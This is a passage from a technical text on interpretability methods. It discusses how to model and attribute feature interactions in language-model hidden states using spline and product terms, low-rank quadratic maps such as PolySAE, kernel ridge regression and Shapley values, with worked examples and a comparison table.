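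Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tried to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error from weighted sums of its features and products of pairs of them. This reduced the error by 23% on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. The weighted sums made up 95.5% of the correction by size, and the products made up 4.5%. The sum of two linear maps is linear, so a better-fitted linear decoder could in principle have supplied most of the gain.

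### Models between linear and fully nonlinear

A researcher can add specific kinds of nonlinearity to an encoding probe and keep the rest linear. Splines are usually the easiest to add. They replace a number, such as a word's position, with several columns, each covering part of its range, and ridge regression then fits a smooth curve. With eight columns each, the four numerical features in the syntax set would need 32 columns, which is very few compared with the 184,000 training rows. Each feature's effect still doesn't depend on the other features, but it is now a curve instead of a single vector. To measure a feature's contribution, the researcher has to remove all its columns together.

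A researcher who already suspects an interaction can add product terms for it. For example, if the effect of a phone may depend on the speaker's sex, 40 extra columns let each phone have a different effect for male and female speakers. The model is still ridge regression, and the drop in test error measures how much the interaction adds. A researcher who tries many products needs fresh test data to check the ones that seem to work.

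Adding products makes the other weights harder to read. In the example $x = y_1 + y_2 + y_1y_2$, both features have a weight of 1. If the researcher codes the same features as 0 and 1 instead, calling them $b_1$ and $b_2$, the formula becomes

$$x = 4\,b_1 b_2 - 1 ,$$

and the separate weights disappear. The predictions and the removal gaps are the same, but the weights no longer describe what a feature does on its own.

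Including every product is seldom practical. With 400 features there are 79,800 pairs, so 184,000 rows give only about 2.3 rows per column. The OLS probe for birth years overfitted badly at a similar ratio.

Low-rank quadratic maps need far fewer weights than full quadratic maps. They compute a few weighted sums of the features, square them, and add a learned vector for each square. Because $(y_1 + y_2)^2$ contains $2y_1y_2$, the squares include products of features. With ten weighted sums and 768 coordinates, the low-rank map needs 11,680 extra weights, while covering all the pairs needs 61 million. The restriction works well if a few patterns account for most of the interactions, as in Lee and Kondor's agreement task, where a model with a single product outperformed the full quadratic model.

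*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in sparse autoencoders, with cubes as well as squares. A linear decoder that adds a "star" vector and a "coffee" vector gives the same result whether a text is about Starbucks or just mentions stars and coffee, so it needs a separate feature to represent the company. PolySAE can instead add a vector for the combination. On GPT-2, this increased the number of weights by 3%.

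Across four language models, PolySAE had about the same reconstruction error as ordinary autoencoders, but classifiers trained on its features scored about 8% higher on average. The products therefore seem to have changed which features the autoencoder learned more than how closely it rebuilt the hidden states. Reconstruction error alone would not have shown this benefit. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that squared error doesn't directly measure whether a property is still predictable from the reconstruction.

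The drawback of adding squared terms is that a feature no longer has one fixed direction. Koromilas and colleagues point out that its contribution depends on which other features are active. The fit also has no closed-form solution, because the weights inside each square multiply the weights outside it, so different training runs may reach different solutions.

Kernel ridge regression still has a single best solution, and it can fit curves and interactions of every order. But for 184,000 training rows, the table of similarities between rows would take about 270 gigabytes, so a researcher has to use a subset or an approximation. The fitted model is also hard to read directly because it has one weight per training row instead of one per feature.

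A kernel that sums separate similarities, one for each feature set, can restore some interpretability because the prediction also splits into one part per set. Each part can be any function of its own set, but the model can't capture interactions between sets. *Mind the Gap* includes a neural network with the same restriction, which processes each type of input separately and then combines the results linearly. Comparing such a model with an unrestricted one shows how much interactions between sets improve the prediction, if there is enough data to fit both well.

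### Sharing out an interaction

Any model with interactions needs a rule for dividing their variance between features. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a feature's contribution over every order in which the researcher could add the features. For two features, the share of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R^2(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[R^2(1,2) - R^2(2)\right] ,$$

where $R^2(1)$ is the score with feature 1 alone and $R^2(1,2)$ the score with both. The shares always add up to the full $R^2$. For $y_1 + y_2 + y_1y_2$, a nonlinear probe scores 1/3 with either feature alone and 1 with both, so each feature gets 1/2.

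The shares don't reveal how much of the variance comes from the interaction. Three quite different coordinates give the same result:

| Coordinate | Removal gap per feature, linear | Removal gap per feature, nonlinear | Shapley share per feature, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1 + y_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $y_1 + y_2 + y_1y_2$ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| $y_1y_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The linear and nonlinear removal gaps together distinguish the three cases.

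Another problem is that a feature can get a Shapley share just because it is correlated with a feature the hidden state stores. In the earlier example of a hidden state that stores only $a$, the correlated feature $b$ correctly has a removal gap of 0, but its Shapley share is 0.32 because $b$ predicts the hidden state well when $a$ is missing.

Claflin's results show how much the order can matter. In one version, Claflin trained the autoencoder and the corrections together and measured how far the reconstructions shifted the language model's next-token probabilities. The weighted sums alone reduced this shift by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. The products therefore contribute 8.6 percentage points if they are added first and 1.0 if they are added second. Their Shapley share is the average of the two, 4.8 points.

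The number of fits doubles with each added feature set. Twenty sets need about a million fits, so researchers with many sets usually sample the orders in which sets are added.

Shapley values also can't recover interactions that the underlying model leaves out. Guo and colleagues predicted brain activity from language-model features and found that about 22% of the variance was shared between feature sets. They say that this shared part absorbs interactions, and they use Shapley values to relax the assumption that the sets contribute independently. But their encoding models are ridge regressions without product terms, so the shared variance comes from correlations between the features, and the effect of a product that is uncorrelated with them stays in the unexplained variance. To attribute that effect to any feature, they would need a model that can represent it.
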